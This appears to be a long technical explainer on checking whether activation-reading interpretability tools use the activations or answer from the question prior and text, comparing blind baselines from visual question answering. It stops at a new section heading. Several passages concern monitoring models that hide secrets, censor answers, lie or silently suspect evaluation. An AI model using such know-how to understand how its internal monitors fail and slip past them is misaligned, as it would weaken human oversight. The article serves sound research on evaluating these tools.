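# Detecting answers that ignore the activations in question-answering interpretability tools

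## What these tools do and how an answer can ignore the activations

Question-answering interpretability tools are language models that take another language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Many of its older methods return scores, single words or lists of features, which a trained researcher then has to interpret. Since 2024, several groups have built tools that take a question such as "What is the model's goal?" and return a sentence. However, a language model writes fluent sentences whether or not the activations contributed anything, and a reader cannot tell from the sentence alone whether they did.

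A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has one vector per token, a list of usually several thousand numbers. This vector is the activation at that layer and token position. In the lowest layers, the activation mostly encodes the token itself. In higher layers, it also carries information about the preceding text and about what the model is likely to write next.

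### Reading an activation by asking about it

Most of these tools follow the same steps. A researcher runs the model under study, the target model, on some text and saves its activations at one layer for one or more tokens. The researcher then writes a prompt for a second language model, the explainer (also called a verbalizer, decoder or oracle), with a question and some placeholder tokens whose own meaning does not matter. While the explainer processes the prompt, the program uses the saved activations to replace or shift the explainer's vectors at the placeholders. The explainer then generates an answer as it would for any prompt, without receiving the text given to the target model.

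Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried this on 20 target models, each given extra training to play the game Taboo by hinting at a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without stating it. They gave the target the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", saved its activations, and asked the explainer "What is the secret word in this text?" Neither prompt contains the word. The explainer named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

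The first tools of this kind used an explainer with no special training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts that lead a model to spell out whatever is at the placeholder. One prompt is a list of repetitions (cat → cat, 135 → 135, hello → hello) that ends in a question mark. The activation replaces the vector at the question mark, and the model continues the pattern by naming what the activation represents. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used a prompt that asks for a description. They applied it to the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successively higher layers, and the model described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and then the king. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) inserts the activation where a message would go and asks the model to repeat or summarise the message. Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers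 that run after the insertion can contribute information that the activation never held. This caution applies to every later tool as well.

A model that hasn't been trained to read activations has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) describes methods that rely on such a model as often brittle. Pan and colleagues instead trained the explainer on examples. They put an instruction before an ordinary prompt ("Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?") and saved the target's activations. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the behaviour that the instruction produces, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The explainer, which starts as a copy of the target, learned to give that answer from the activations and the question. The dataset holds 16,732 such examples. In some of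 them, Pan and colleagues withheld the activations over the instruction and supplied only those over the prompt that followed, such as the question about the sky, because the explainer could otherwise get the answer almost directly from the instruction's own tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues kept this approach and widened the training data to about a million examples of three kinds. About 64,000 are questions from Pan and colleagues about an instruction that the target received. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true, adapted from seven existing classification datasets. In the remaining 600,000, which need no human labels, the explainer receives activations from a stretch of ordinary text and has to predict the words just before or just after it. The resulting explainer is called an Activation Oracle.

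Activation Oracles add the target's activation to the explainer's own vector. Write hᵢ for the i-th activation from the target and eᵢ for the explainer's vector at the i-th placeholder after its second layer (Karvonen and colleagues use the letters v and h for the two). The explainer continues its computation with

e′ᵢ = eᵢ + ‖eᵢ‖ · hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing hᵢ by its length keeps only its direction. Multiplying by ‖eᵢ‖ then gives the added vector the same length as the one already in place, which is why Karvonen and colleagues speak of norm matching ("norm" is another word for length). One explainer can therefore accept activations from different layers without separate calibration, although it never receives whatever the target encodes in the length alone. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced the vector outright,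 as Pan and colleagues do, the explainer's vectors at the placeholders grew during training by a factor of up to 100,000. Their version for Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, does use replacement, with the activation scaled to a constant length.

The explainer can be a different model from the target. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a small trainable adapter that converts one model's activations into inputs for another, and tests it across the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen model families.

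Natural language autoencoders are trained without question-answer pairs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor turns z back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that nobody can check a description of an activation directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes, so the quality of the reconstruction serves as a substitute. Both models first learn from another language model's summaries of the source text, so that they start from readable English. The trained pairs recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

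The verbalizer receives the same fixed prompt every time, so it has no question from which to infer an answer. If a description contained no information from h, the reconstructor could do no better than predict the average activation, and the recovered variance would be zero. High recovered variance therefore rules out descriptions that ignore the activation altogether, but individual claims in a description can still ignore it. For example, when the activation comes from a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king whom the text never mentions. Researchers call such a specific, unsupported claim a confabulation.

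### When an answer ignores the activation

An explainer assigns a probability to every possible answer a, given a question q and an activation h. In the notation p(a | q, h), which matches the way *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) sets up the problem, the vertical bar means "given". Let p(a | q) be the probability of the same answer when the explainer has the question and no information about h. The answer ignores the activation when

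p(a | q, h) = p(a | q)

The equation means that supplying this activation did not change the probability of the answer. If it holds for every answer and every activation, the explainer ignores activations entirely on that question. In practice, explainers ignore activations to varying degrees, depending on both the question and the activation. The same explainer may use the activation when asked about the language of a text but ignore it when asked about the target's intentions.

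Chen and colleagues built nearly this comparison into SelfIE. Their relevancy score for each word of an explanation is the word's probability with the activation in place minus its probability without it, given the same preceding words. The score is meant for explanations such as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", where the activation may represent only the mountain and the model may add the detail about tourists because it is a likely way to finish the sentence. Because the score takes the preceding words as given, "tourist" can score near zero even when the sentence would never have appeared without the activation.

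An answer can also depend on h without revealing anything particular about the target. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "privileged" for information that a researcher can get by inspecting the target's internals but not by prompting it. They distinguish this from information about the target's input and from the explainer's own knowledge. The question itself is a fourth possible source of an answer.

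The question prior is the probability the explainer would give each answer if it saw only the question. If the answer to most yes-or-no questions in its training data was yes, the explainer will lean towards yes. The order of the options can also matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers asked "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" with the options in both orders and averaged the results, to allow for a bias towards the last option. An answer that comes entirely from the question prior satisfies the equation above.

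Answers based on text recovered from the activation are harder to notice. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as text inversion, in which the explainer infers what the target was reading and answers from that reconstruction, as any model could if given the text. The answer changes when h changes, so the equation does not hold, but the user usually has the text already and learns nothing new about the target.

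The explainer often adds its own knowledge to what it reads from the activation. Suppose the target reads a phrase about LeBron James and the question is which sport this athlete plays. The explainer may get only the name from the activation and supply "basketball" from its own training. The answer doesn't show whether the target connects the name with the sport. Li and colleagues found that on published benchmarks of this sort, a model given only the text did about as well as the explainers. Anthropic describes a less obvious case, in which the target may represent several facts about a user without combining them to conclude that the user is Irish, while an explainer trained to guess demographics draws that conclusion itself.

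What remains is the target model's particular state, meaning what it has stored or computed, or is disposed to do, beyond what is in its input. Most users of these tools want to learn about this state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example with Taboo models, using three variants of one base model, each with its own secret word. The text, prompt and verbalizer were the same for all three, but the verbalizer produced three different answers, so the difference has to come from the targets.

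Whether an answer is correct is a separate matter. Take a target whose secret word is "moon", and an explainer that has to name the word:

| | The answer depends on the activation | The answer ignores the activation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "Moon" for this target, and "cloud" for a target whose word is "cloud" | "Moon" for every target, which happens to be right for this one |
| **Wrong** | "Password", a word from the text the target was reading | "Secret", a word from the question |

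The correct answers are made up for illustration. The wrong ones follow *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which sorts an explainer's errors into words copied from the question, such as "secret", and words that occur only in the target's prompt, such as "password". Accuracy is the share of answers that fall in the top row, so it doesn't distinguish between that row's two cells. For example, if most targets in a test set had the secret word "moon", an explainer that always said "moon" would have high accuracy. Accuracy also counts the two errors in the bottom row equally, although only "password" shows that information from the activation is reaching the answer.

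### The comparison with visual question answering

Researchers in computer vision met this problem earlier. In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a written question about it, such as "What colour is the banana?", and returns a short answer. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a system can do well on that question without using the image. Early VQA systems relied heavily on such regularities.

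An explainer closely resembles a VQA system, with the activation in place of the image. In both fields, the answers that are common in training shape the question prior. An explainer that receives no activations corresponds to a VQA system that receives no image. The two are similar partly because Pan and colleagues took the idea of LatentQA from VQA. They modelled their dataset on earlier work that used a language model to turn pairs of images and text into VQA training examples. The adapters in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* likewise follow designs that connect image encoders to language models. Still, lessons from VQA do not fully apply to explainers, for three reasons.

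A VQA system that draws its answer from the image has largely done its task, whereas an explainer that draws its answer from the activation may only have rebuilt the target's input, because activations carry the text that produced them. Some training even teaches explainers to do this. The context-prediction examples for Activation Oracles ask for neighbouring words, and the first training stage of *Universal Activation Verbalizer* is reconstructing the input text. Karvonen and colleagues gave extra weight to examples with a single activation because text inversion is enough to answer many classification questions when the explainer has activations from a whole passage. A test for explainers therefore has to establish both that the activation affected the answer and that it contributed something a reader of the text would lack. The line between what the text provides and what the activation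 adds is not always sharp. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B reported hidden attributes of documents, such as the native language of an essay's writer, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the documents themselves, even though the documents contained the clues. This held under almost every phrasing of the prompt.

Nobody can look at an activation and write down the right answer, as an annotator can with a photograph. Labels have to come from elsewhere, such as the instruction the target received, the known category of its text, or a secret that researchers trained into it. These labels all record what went into the target, but the activation at a given layer and token may not hold that information. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes truths about the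 input, truths determined by the hidden state, and truths about the model's whole process, such as its plans and intentions. Only truths about the input can be checked without already knowing what the model knows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no true answer to compare with when they looked for signs that a model suspected a test without saying so. They instead checked whether such signs were more frequent on test transcripts than in ordinary use, and whether they became rarer when the tests looked more realistic. Missing labels also affect training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* suggests that a training question whose answer is absent from the activations may reward guessing, and an explainer has to base such guesses on the question prior.

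An explainer copied from the target shares the target's knowledge, a problem with no parallel in VQA because a photograph has no knowledge to share. The question prior in VQA is right when the world is regular, as with bananas. An explainer's prior can also be right because the explainer and the target learned the same facts in the same training, so the answer the explainer would give without the activation will often match what the target would have said. Agreement between them is then weak evidence that the explainer used any information from the activation. The Taboo models avoid most of this difficulty because the explainer starts from the model as it was before training on the secret, though it could still guess a common word by luck. Choosing an explainer from another model family helps less than one might expect on general-knowledge questions, because both models will have learned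 from much the same public text.

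## Asking the question without the activations

The simplest way to test whether an explainer needs the activations is to withhold them. A researcher asks the explainer every question in a test set twice, once with the target model's activations and once without, and scores both sets of answers by the same rule. The second score is the blind baseline. If it is close to the first, the explainer could have gotten most of its score without using the activations. Most experience with this test comes from VQA, where researchers ran it early and have since found several ways it can mislead.

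### Early results on images

DAQUAR, one of the first VQA datasets, contains 12,468 question-answer pairs about photographs of indoor scenes. In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) trained a neural network to answer the questions from the images, and a second version that received only the question. The full network answered 19.43% of the test questions correctly and the question-only network 17.15%. On a smaller version of the dataset, limited to 37 kinds of object, the scores were 34.68% and 32.32%. The best earlier system, which used human annotations of the objects in each image, had scored 7.86% on the full dataset, less than half the question-only network's score.

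People who saw the images answered 50.20% of the questions correctly, and people who had to guess without them answered 7.34% correctly (the paper's text gives 7.86%, but in its table that is the earlier system's score). The question-only network probably beat the people who guessed because, unlike them, it had trained on thousands of DAQUAR's answers. It could learn, for example, that about 90% of the answers are a single word and that the most common answer is "2".

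The longer version of *Ask Your Neurons* (Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz, 2016) measured how much of this needs a neural network. Answering "2" to every question scored 4.97%. Sorting the questions into five types (colour, count, size, position and the rest) and giving the most common training answer for each type scored 11.35%. A look-up table that returned the most common training answer to the same question, and no answer if the question was not in the table, scored 15.44%. Some of the network's guesses without the image were sensible, such as "brown" for the colour of a cabinet, but others came from accidents of the dataset. It answered "6" to "How many burner knobs are there?" because the same question had that answer in training, where it was about a different image.

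The pattern held on VQA, a much larger dataset with about 614,000 questions on 205,000 photographs. Malinowski and colleagues' best question-only network scored 48.86%, and adding images raised this to 55.52%. On both datasets, the question-only score is about 88% of the score with images.

A pair of scores shows how much images help overall, but not whether a system uses the image for a particular question. A system might still check the image to confirm that a banana is yellow, even if it could guess the color without looking. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) examines individual questions. It takes 263 questions that the VQA dataset asks about at least 25 images each, and counts how often a system gives the same answer for different images. For 56% of these questions, a standard network gave the same answer for at least half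 the images. Two newer systems, which give more weight to some regions of the image than to others, did so for 42% and 40%.

Repeating an answer across images is not always a fault, since the right answer may repeat too. The people who wrote the questions were looking at the images, so they tended to ask "What covers the ground?" when snow covered it. Where the standard network repeated an answer on 50 to 55% of the images, its accuracy was 56%, slightly above its overall 54%. Two other measurements point more clearly to a fault. For 40% of questions, the network had reached its final answer after the first half of the words. Agrawal and colleagues also replaced the image with an average over all images, or the question with an average over all questions, and then restored the real input. Restoring the question changed about 40% more answers than restoring the image.

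### Why training rewards the shortcut

Agrawal and colleagues remark that this behaviour is in a sense correct, because training asks a system to reproduce the statistics of its dataset. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, make the point exact. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(correct answer). For a system that ignores the image, the lowest possible loss is H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains about the answer A given the question Q. For a system that uses the image V, it is H(A | Q, V). The difference is

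H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. It equals the whole penalty for ignoring the image.

Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" for 90% of images, and the image always determines the answer. Ignoring the image then adds 0.47 bits per question to the loss, compared with one bit if the answers were evenly split. When the question nearly determines the answer, the increase is close to zero, and a low training loss no longer shows whether the system uses the image.

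The same formula holds for an explainer, with the activation h in place of V, and gives a rough way to rank training examples. In the context-prediction examples for Activation Oracles, the question contains no hint of which words came before or after, so an explainer that ignores the activation has a much higher loss. Ignoring the activation adds at most one bit of loss on a yes-or-no question about the target, and none on a question whose answer the activation doesn't contain.

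The formula compares ideal systems and doesn't predict which one training will produce. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the starting point favours the shortcut. The language model inside a vision-language system has already been trained extensively on text, so it answers well from the question before it can use the image, and little error remains to teach it to use the image. Explainers start in much the same position, because they can already read the question as ordinary text but haven't yet learned to interpret the activation.

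### Vision-language models without their images

Vision-language models, which attach an image encoder to a large language model, bring far more knowledge to a question than the networks of 2016 did. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the images from four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks. The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average and rarely gave any sign that something was missing. On a separate set of 200 questions, also asked without images, the models tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages, and noticed no difference between them and descriptions the models wrote with an image present.

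The 70 to 80% figure is the blind score divided by the full score, with no correction for guessing. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and about 48% without, a ratio of 63%. Random guessing would score 25%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 23 points out of 51, or 45%. This is still a large share, given that the benchmark's designers had already removed the questions that text-only models could solve.

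A small model can do better still if it is trained on questions from the same benchmark. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading vision-language model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Other measurements from 2026 show a problem of similar size. In *MMGist* (2026), models that received only the text correctly answered 66.7% of AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% of MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. Across ten kinds of image, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, Ahmed and colleagues found that at least one of five models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image. That figure is higher than any single model's score would be, because a lucky guess by any of the five counts. The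 benefit of having the image ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points across domains.

But blind scores are not always high. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a benchmark on which six openly available models scored 40 to 69% on the original questions with the image and only 5 to 9% without it. Blind scores therefore depend heavily on the test set, and we can infer little about one test set from a blind score on another.

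Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two kinds of shortcut that a blind score mixes together. A knowledge-based shortcut uses what a language model learned in its general training, such as the usual height of a refrigerator. A statistical shortcut uses regularities in the questions and answers of one benchmark. For example, "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos of rooms.

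An untrained model can exploit the first kind immediately but has to learn the second. To measure what it could learn, Brown and colleagues split a test set into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this for each part, so no model was scored on questions it had trained on. The table gives the average scores. Guessing at random among four options would score 25.

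| Benchmark | Blind score, untrained | Blind score after training on the other parts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, and both have strong statistical shortcuts. MMMU has few shortcuts that this model could learn, but the much larger GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without seeing the images, presumably from general knowledge. MMStar's designers chose questions that need the image, but the untrained model scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench, so an ordinary blind test would have made the two look equally safe.

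When Brown and colleagues trained a vision-language model on 10,000 new questions from the VSI-Bench templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. Anyone who saw only the first number would have wrongly concluded that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

### Running the baseline on an explainer

For an explainer, "without the activations" can mean several things. The versions below go roughly from cheap to expensive.

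| What produces the answers | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each type of question | How far uneven answer frequencies go on their own |
| An ordinary language model given only the question | General knowledge, and hints in the wording or the options |
| The explainer with activations removed, zeroed or averaged | What this explainer says when its usual input is missing |
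| The explainer with activations from random text | This explainer's question prior, with inputs of a familiar kind |
| A new explainer trained without activations | What training can teach about the answers from the questions alone |

A baseline that always gives the most common answer takes a few minutes to compute and often accounts for a surprising amount of an explainer's score. In the Taboo experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, if all 20 targets had different secret words and counted equally, always answering "moon" would score 5%, well below their explainer's 21%. On a set of yes-or-no questions about deception where 80% of the right answers are "yes", always answering "yes" would score 80%, and few explainers would beat that by much. Researchers should take the most common answer from the training data where possible, because taking it from the test set uses information the explainer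 never had.

A sensible choice for the second row is the original language model, before it was trained on activations to become the explainer. Any difference between its answers and the explainer's answers without activations then reflects how that training changed the blind answers.

The wording of the blind prompt affects the result. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images under two prompts. One simply left out the image, while the other also told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks with the second prompt. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. A prompt that announces the missing input can therefore understate how well a model can answer the questions without it. An explainer should get exactly the prompt it gets in normal use,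 with no mention that the activations are missing.

Refusals need their own scoring rule. On CV-Bench, many of the untrained model's blind answers did not name an option. Brown and colleagues gave these the credit that a random choice would earn, and found that training added 13.1 points. Scoring them as wrong would have raised the gain to 18.4 points, but part of that would have come from learning the answer format. An explainer without activations may likewise reply that it cannot tell, which is the right reply. If that counts as an error, the blind score falls even though the questions are no harder to guess. Reporting the refusal rate next to both scores avoids this confusion.

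Once both scores are in hand, the share of the explainer's success that the question could account for is

(blind score − chance) / (full score − chance)

Magata and Shimomura's *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* reports a figure of this kind for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes were trained to detect when an answer has no support in the documents the model was given. One probe scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A version given the answer but not the documents or the query accounted for 80.6% of the signal above baseline. Access to activations therefore did not guarantee that the probe compared the answer with the documents.

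The formula uses totals, which can be equal even when the individual answers differ. An explainer might be right on 60 questions with activations and on a different 60 without them, so comparing the two answers to each question also helps. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses such a comparison because nobody can tell from an answer alone whether a model used the image, but it treats the result as a proxy for image use. Two identical answers may have different causes, since an explainer can read "basketball" from an activation in one run and guess it in the other. With small test sets, a significance test is also needed before treating a gap as real.

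### When the missing input causes the failure

Removing the activations takes away information, but it also gives the explainer a kind of input it never saw in training. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a vision-language model's training loss depends only on inputs with a valid image, so training doesn't determine what the model does with a blank one. It may rely on the question prior, invent a likely image and answer from that, or perform badly. If an explainer performs badly without activations for this reason, its blind score is too low, and the activations look more important than they are.

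*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi et al., 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The vision-language model LLaVA answered 88.29% of a set of VQA questions correctly with the original photographs, and 72.30% with a written description in place of each photograph. When LLaVA was instead given a new picture that an image generator had drawn from each description, accuracy rose to 84.36%, although the generator had only the description to work from. Most of the original loss therefore came from the lack of an image rather than from missing information.

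They also found that LLaVA, without images, scored 39.77% on purely textual exam questions, while Vicuna, the language model inside it, scored 53.87%. This comparison is harder to interpret because supplying LLaVA with generated pictures raised its score only to 40.05%, so its training on images may have made it worse at handling text even when it has a picture. Either way, removing the image from a vision-language model does not restore the original language model, and removing the activations from an explainer will not restore its original model either. This is one reason to run the second row of the table separately.

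How unfamiliar each version is to the explainer depends on how the tool inserts activations. An Activation Oracle rescales the activation hᵢ to the length of the placeholder's own vector eᵢ, then adds it to eᵢ. Skipping the addition leaves eᵢ by itself, which never happened in training. Zeroing hᵢ gives the same result, but the formula divides hᵢ by its length, so the program has to skip that step or guard against dividing by zero. In tools that replace the placeholder's vector, zeroing puts a zero vector there, which is probably even less like anything in the explainer's training.

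Averaging many activations avoids the empty vector but may leave information in place. Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026), in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, used a tool that turns a document into a vector, then uses the vector to adjust a language model so that it can answer questions about the document. For each subfield of physics, they averaged the vectors of all its papers and asked the model to name the field. Language models acting as judges accepted the name for 73.3% of the subfields, but for none of the groups that the researchers assembled at random. An average over test items that share a topic can therefore reveal the topic. An Activation Oracle makes this worse because it rescales even a faint average to full strength. A researcher who wants an uninformative average should take it over a broad mixture of unrelated text.

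Activations from random text look normal to the explainer, and they come closest to the definition of the question prior. Write h′ for an activation from a text chosen without regard to the question. Averaging over many such texts gives

p(a | q) ≈ average of p(a | q, h′)

The researcher should use many texts per question, because any single text may bias the answer towards its own content. A question and an activation can also make an odd pair even when the explainer is familiar with each. For example, it has probably never trained on anything like a question about a secret word paired with an activation from a recipe.

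Only retraining fully removes the mismatch between the explainer's training and test inputs. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the standard procedure. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from both the training and test sets, trains a new model from scratch on the stripped training set, and scores it on the stripped test set. For an explainer, this means starting from the same language model and repeating the training with the same questions and answers, but with nothing at the placeholders.

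Retraining has two drawbacks. First, it can take as much compute as building the explainer did, although the method of Brown and colleagues needs less. Training on four fifths of a test set and scoring the rest took 36 minutes for all 5,130 VSI-Bench questions on one graphics processor. An explainer's test set may contain several questions about the same target or text, and these should stay in the same part. Second, the retrained model is not the explainer under test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that partial-input baselines in general can show that a cue exists but not that a given model relies on it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) addresses this problem by changing the rest of the input and checking whether the prediction changes.

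The retrained and random-text baselines are therefore best used together. If both are high, the test set is easy to guess and the explainer does guess. If only the retrained baseline is high, a shortcut was available but this explainer does not seem to depend on it.

### Two results from Activation Oracles

Jakkli and colleagues tried the publicly released Activation Oracles for the Qwen3 language models on safety-related tasks. They describe the work in a blog post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, and a 2026 conference paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*.

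One experiment used topics on which Qwen3 models refuse to answer or give false answers, although they have learned the facts. Jakkli and colleagues saved the target's activations on prompts about Falun Gong, the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square and the detention of Uyghurs, and asked the explainer whether the target was hiding something. They asked three questions about each topic, with and without the activations. With activations, the explainer detected the censorship in 1 of 3 answers on Falun Gong, 2 of 3 on Tiananmen and 2 of 3 on the Uyghurs. Without them, the counts were 2, 3 and 2 out of 3.

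The explainer was correct 7 out of 9 times without the activations and 5 out of 9 times with them, which is far too little evidence to show that activations do harm. The result does show that the correct answers with activations are not evidence that the explainer read them, since it is a copy of Qwen3 with further training and could produce those answers from the question and its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that the further training also made the model censor itself less, which would explain why it answered so freely without activations. The explainer distinguished sensitive topics from harmless ones every time, but they consider that an easy test.

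In the other experiment, the target received an arithmetic problem and had to answer without writing out any steps. Before the target answered, Jakkli and colleagues asked the explainer what the number would be. For four problems whose true answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138, the explainer output "the number 10" each time. A differently worded question mostly produced "value of 12". The number thus changed with the wording of the question but almost never with the problem, as one would expect from an explainer that answers from its question prior.

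The constant answer was obvious without a blind run because the test set had many different right answers. Still, the result is weaker than it looks. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that the right number might have been high on the explainer's list of likely answers each time, with "10" always slightly ahead. The activation would then have changed the probabilities without changing the top answer, but they did not test for this. The activations at the layer they used also might not yet have contained the result. Or the target could have got the harder problems wrong, leaving no correct number to read, although the explainer failed in the same way on 1 + 1. The conference paper recommends that every future evaluation of Activation Oracles include a run without activations.

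### Why a low blind score is not enough

A high blind score indicates a problem with a test set, but a test set with a low blind score can still have problems. Feng and colleagues showed this with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Given a premise ("Animals are running") and a hypothesis ("Animals are outdoors"), a system has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The blind baseline is a model that sees only the hypothesis.

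Feng and colleagues built a version of the dataset that passes the test but is worthless. They copied each hypothesis three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the label itself, such as the word "Entailment". A model that sees only the hypothesis cannot do better than chance, because each hypothesis appears equally often with every label, but a model that also sees the premise only has to copy it.

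A model that saw only the premise would expose this trick, so they made another version that defeats both checks. Each premise and each hypothesis begins with a code word, and only the combination gives the label. For example, A with B means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, and A with F means that it contradicts the premise. A model that sees both code words can therefore give the right label without understanding the sentences.

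Real data contains milder cases. A classifier that Feng and colleagues trained on SNLI scored 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with only the hypothesis. When they added the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, the score rose to 74.6%, so the classifier could now solve about 15% of the items that would have counted as hard under the blind baseline. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". Nobody could infer a contradiction from that word, but several training examples paired a child smiling at a camera with a hypothesis about crying, and the classifier had learned the association.

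Explainers can have the same problem, with the activation in the role of the premise. For example, a test set might pair activations from 500 honest and 500 deceptive conversations with the single question "Is the model lying?" A blind baseline can't beat 50% on this set, because the question is always the same and the answers are balanced. But if the deceptive conversations all begin with an instruction to lie, an explainer could score 100% by recovering that instruction from the activations, which is text inversion, without detecting anything about deception in the target.

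## Comparing the answers with what the text alone suggests

A blind baseline can't detect text inversion, so researchers also compare the explainer with a text reader, a language model that gets the question and the target's text but no activations. The text reader's score is called the text baseline.

In principle, activations add nothing to the text, because the target computes them from it. Write x for the text up to some token and f for the target's computation up to some layer, so that h = f(x). A reader that could carry out f would never need h. For any single target and any kind of answer A, the conditional mutual information is therefore

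I(A; H | Q, X) = 0

In practice, activations can still help. A reader usually can't work out f(x), much as a programmer can have a program's source code and still not know what it will print. The reader may also not know f, for instance when the target was trained with a secret, as the Taboo models were. A text baseline therefore measures what one particular reader can work out, and its result depends on the reader and the amount of text.

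### Choosing the text and the reader

The table lists the main versions. "Probed tokens" are the tokens whose activations the explainer receives.

| What the reader gets | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|
| The text of the probed tokens only | Too easy to beat, because activations also carry earlier text |
| All the text up to the last probed token | Can be too hard to beat, because the activations may hold only part of that text |
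| Text rebuilt from the activations | Depends on how well the rebuilding works |
| All the text, after training on the explainer's questions and answers | Can cost as much as training the explainer |

Jakkli and colleagues used the first version in several tests of the Activation Oracle for Qwen3-32B. They took activations from short stretches of Qwen3-32B's written reasoning and asked the oracle for the neighbouring words. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards correct words and penalises wrong ones, the oracle scored 0.38 for the next words and 0.45 for the previous ones. A language model given the probed tokens as text scored 0.30 and 0.20. The gap is larger for the previous words, which an explainer can recover through text inversion alone.

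In another test, the explainer had to pick which of four kinds of shift the target's reasoning was making. It answered 66% of 15 questions correctly, compared with 47% for a reader that saw only fragments such as ". Wait". With so few questions, a gap of about three correct answers is too small to establish a difference.

Giving the reader the whole text is a stricter test. On the topics that Qwen3 models censor, an ordinary Qwen3 that read the conversation detected the censorship in 5 of 9 answers, the same number as the explainer with activations. But this test can also be unfair to the explainer if it gets too few activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and graded the answers out of 5. The original Activation Oracle scored 1.26 with the activation of the last token only, and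 2.10 with the activations of the last 50 tokens. An ordinary Qwen3-8B with the full text scored between these two. The explainer matched it at about 20 activations and beat it at 50. Bauer and colleagues recommend using at least 20.

Neither result shows whether the explainer read anything from the activations beyond the text itself. With 50 activations, it has access to much of the recent text. It has also trained on a million questions about activations, while the ordinary model has had no comparable training.

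### Six kinds of question that the text already answers

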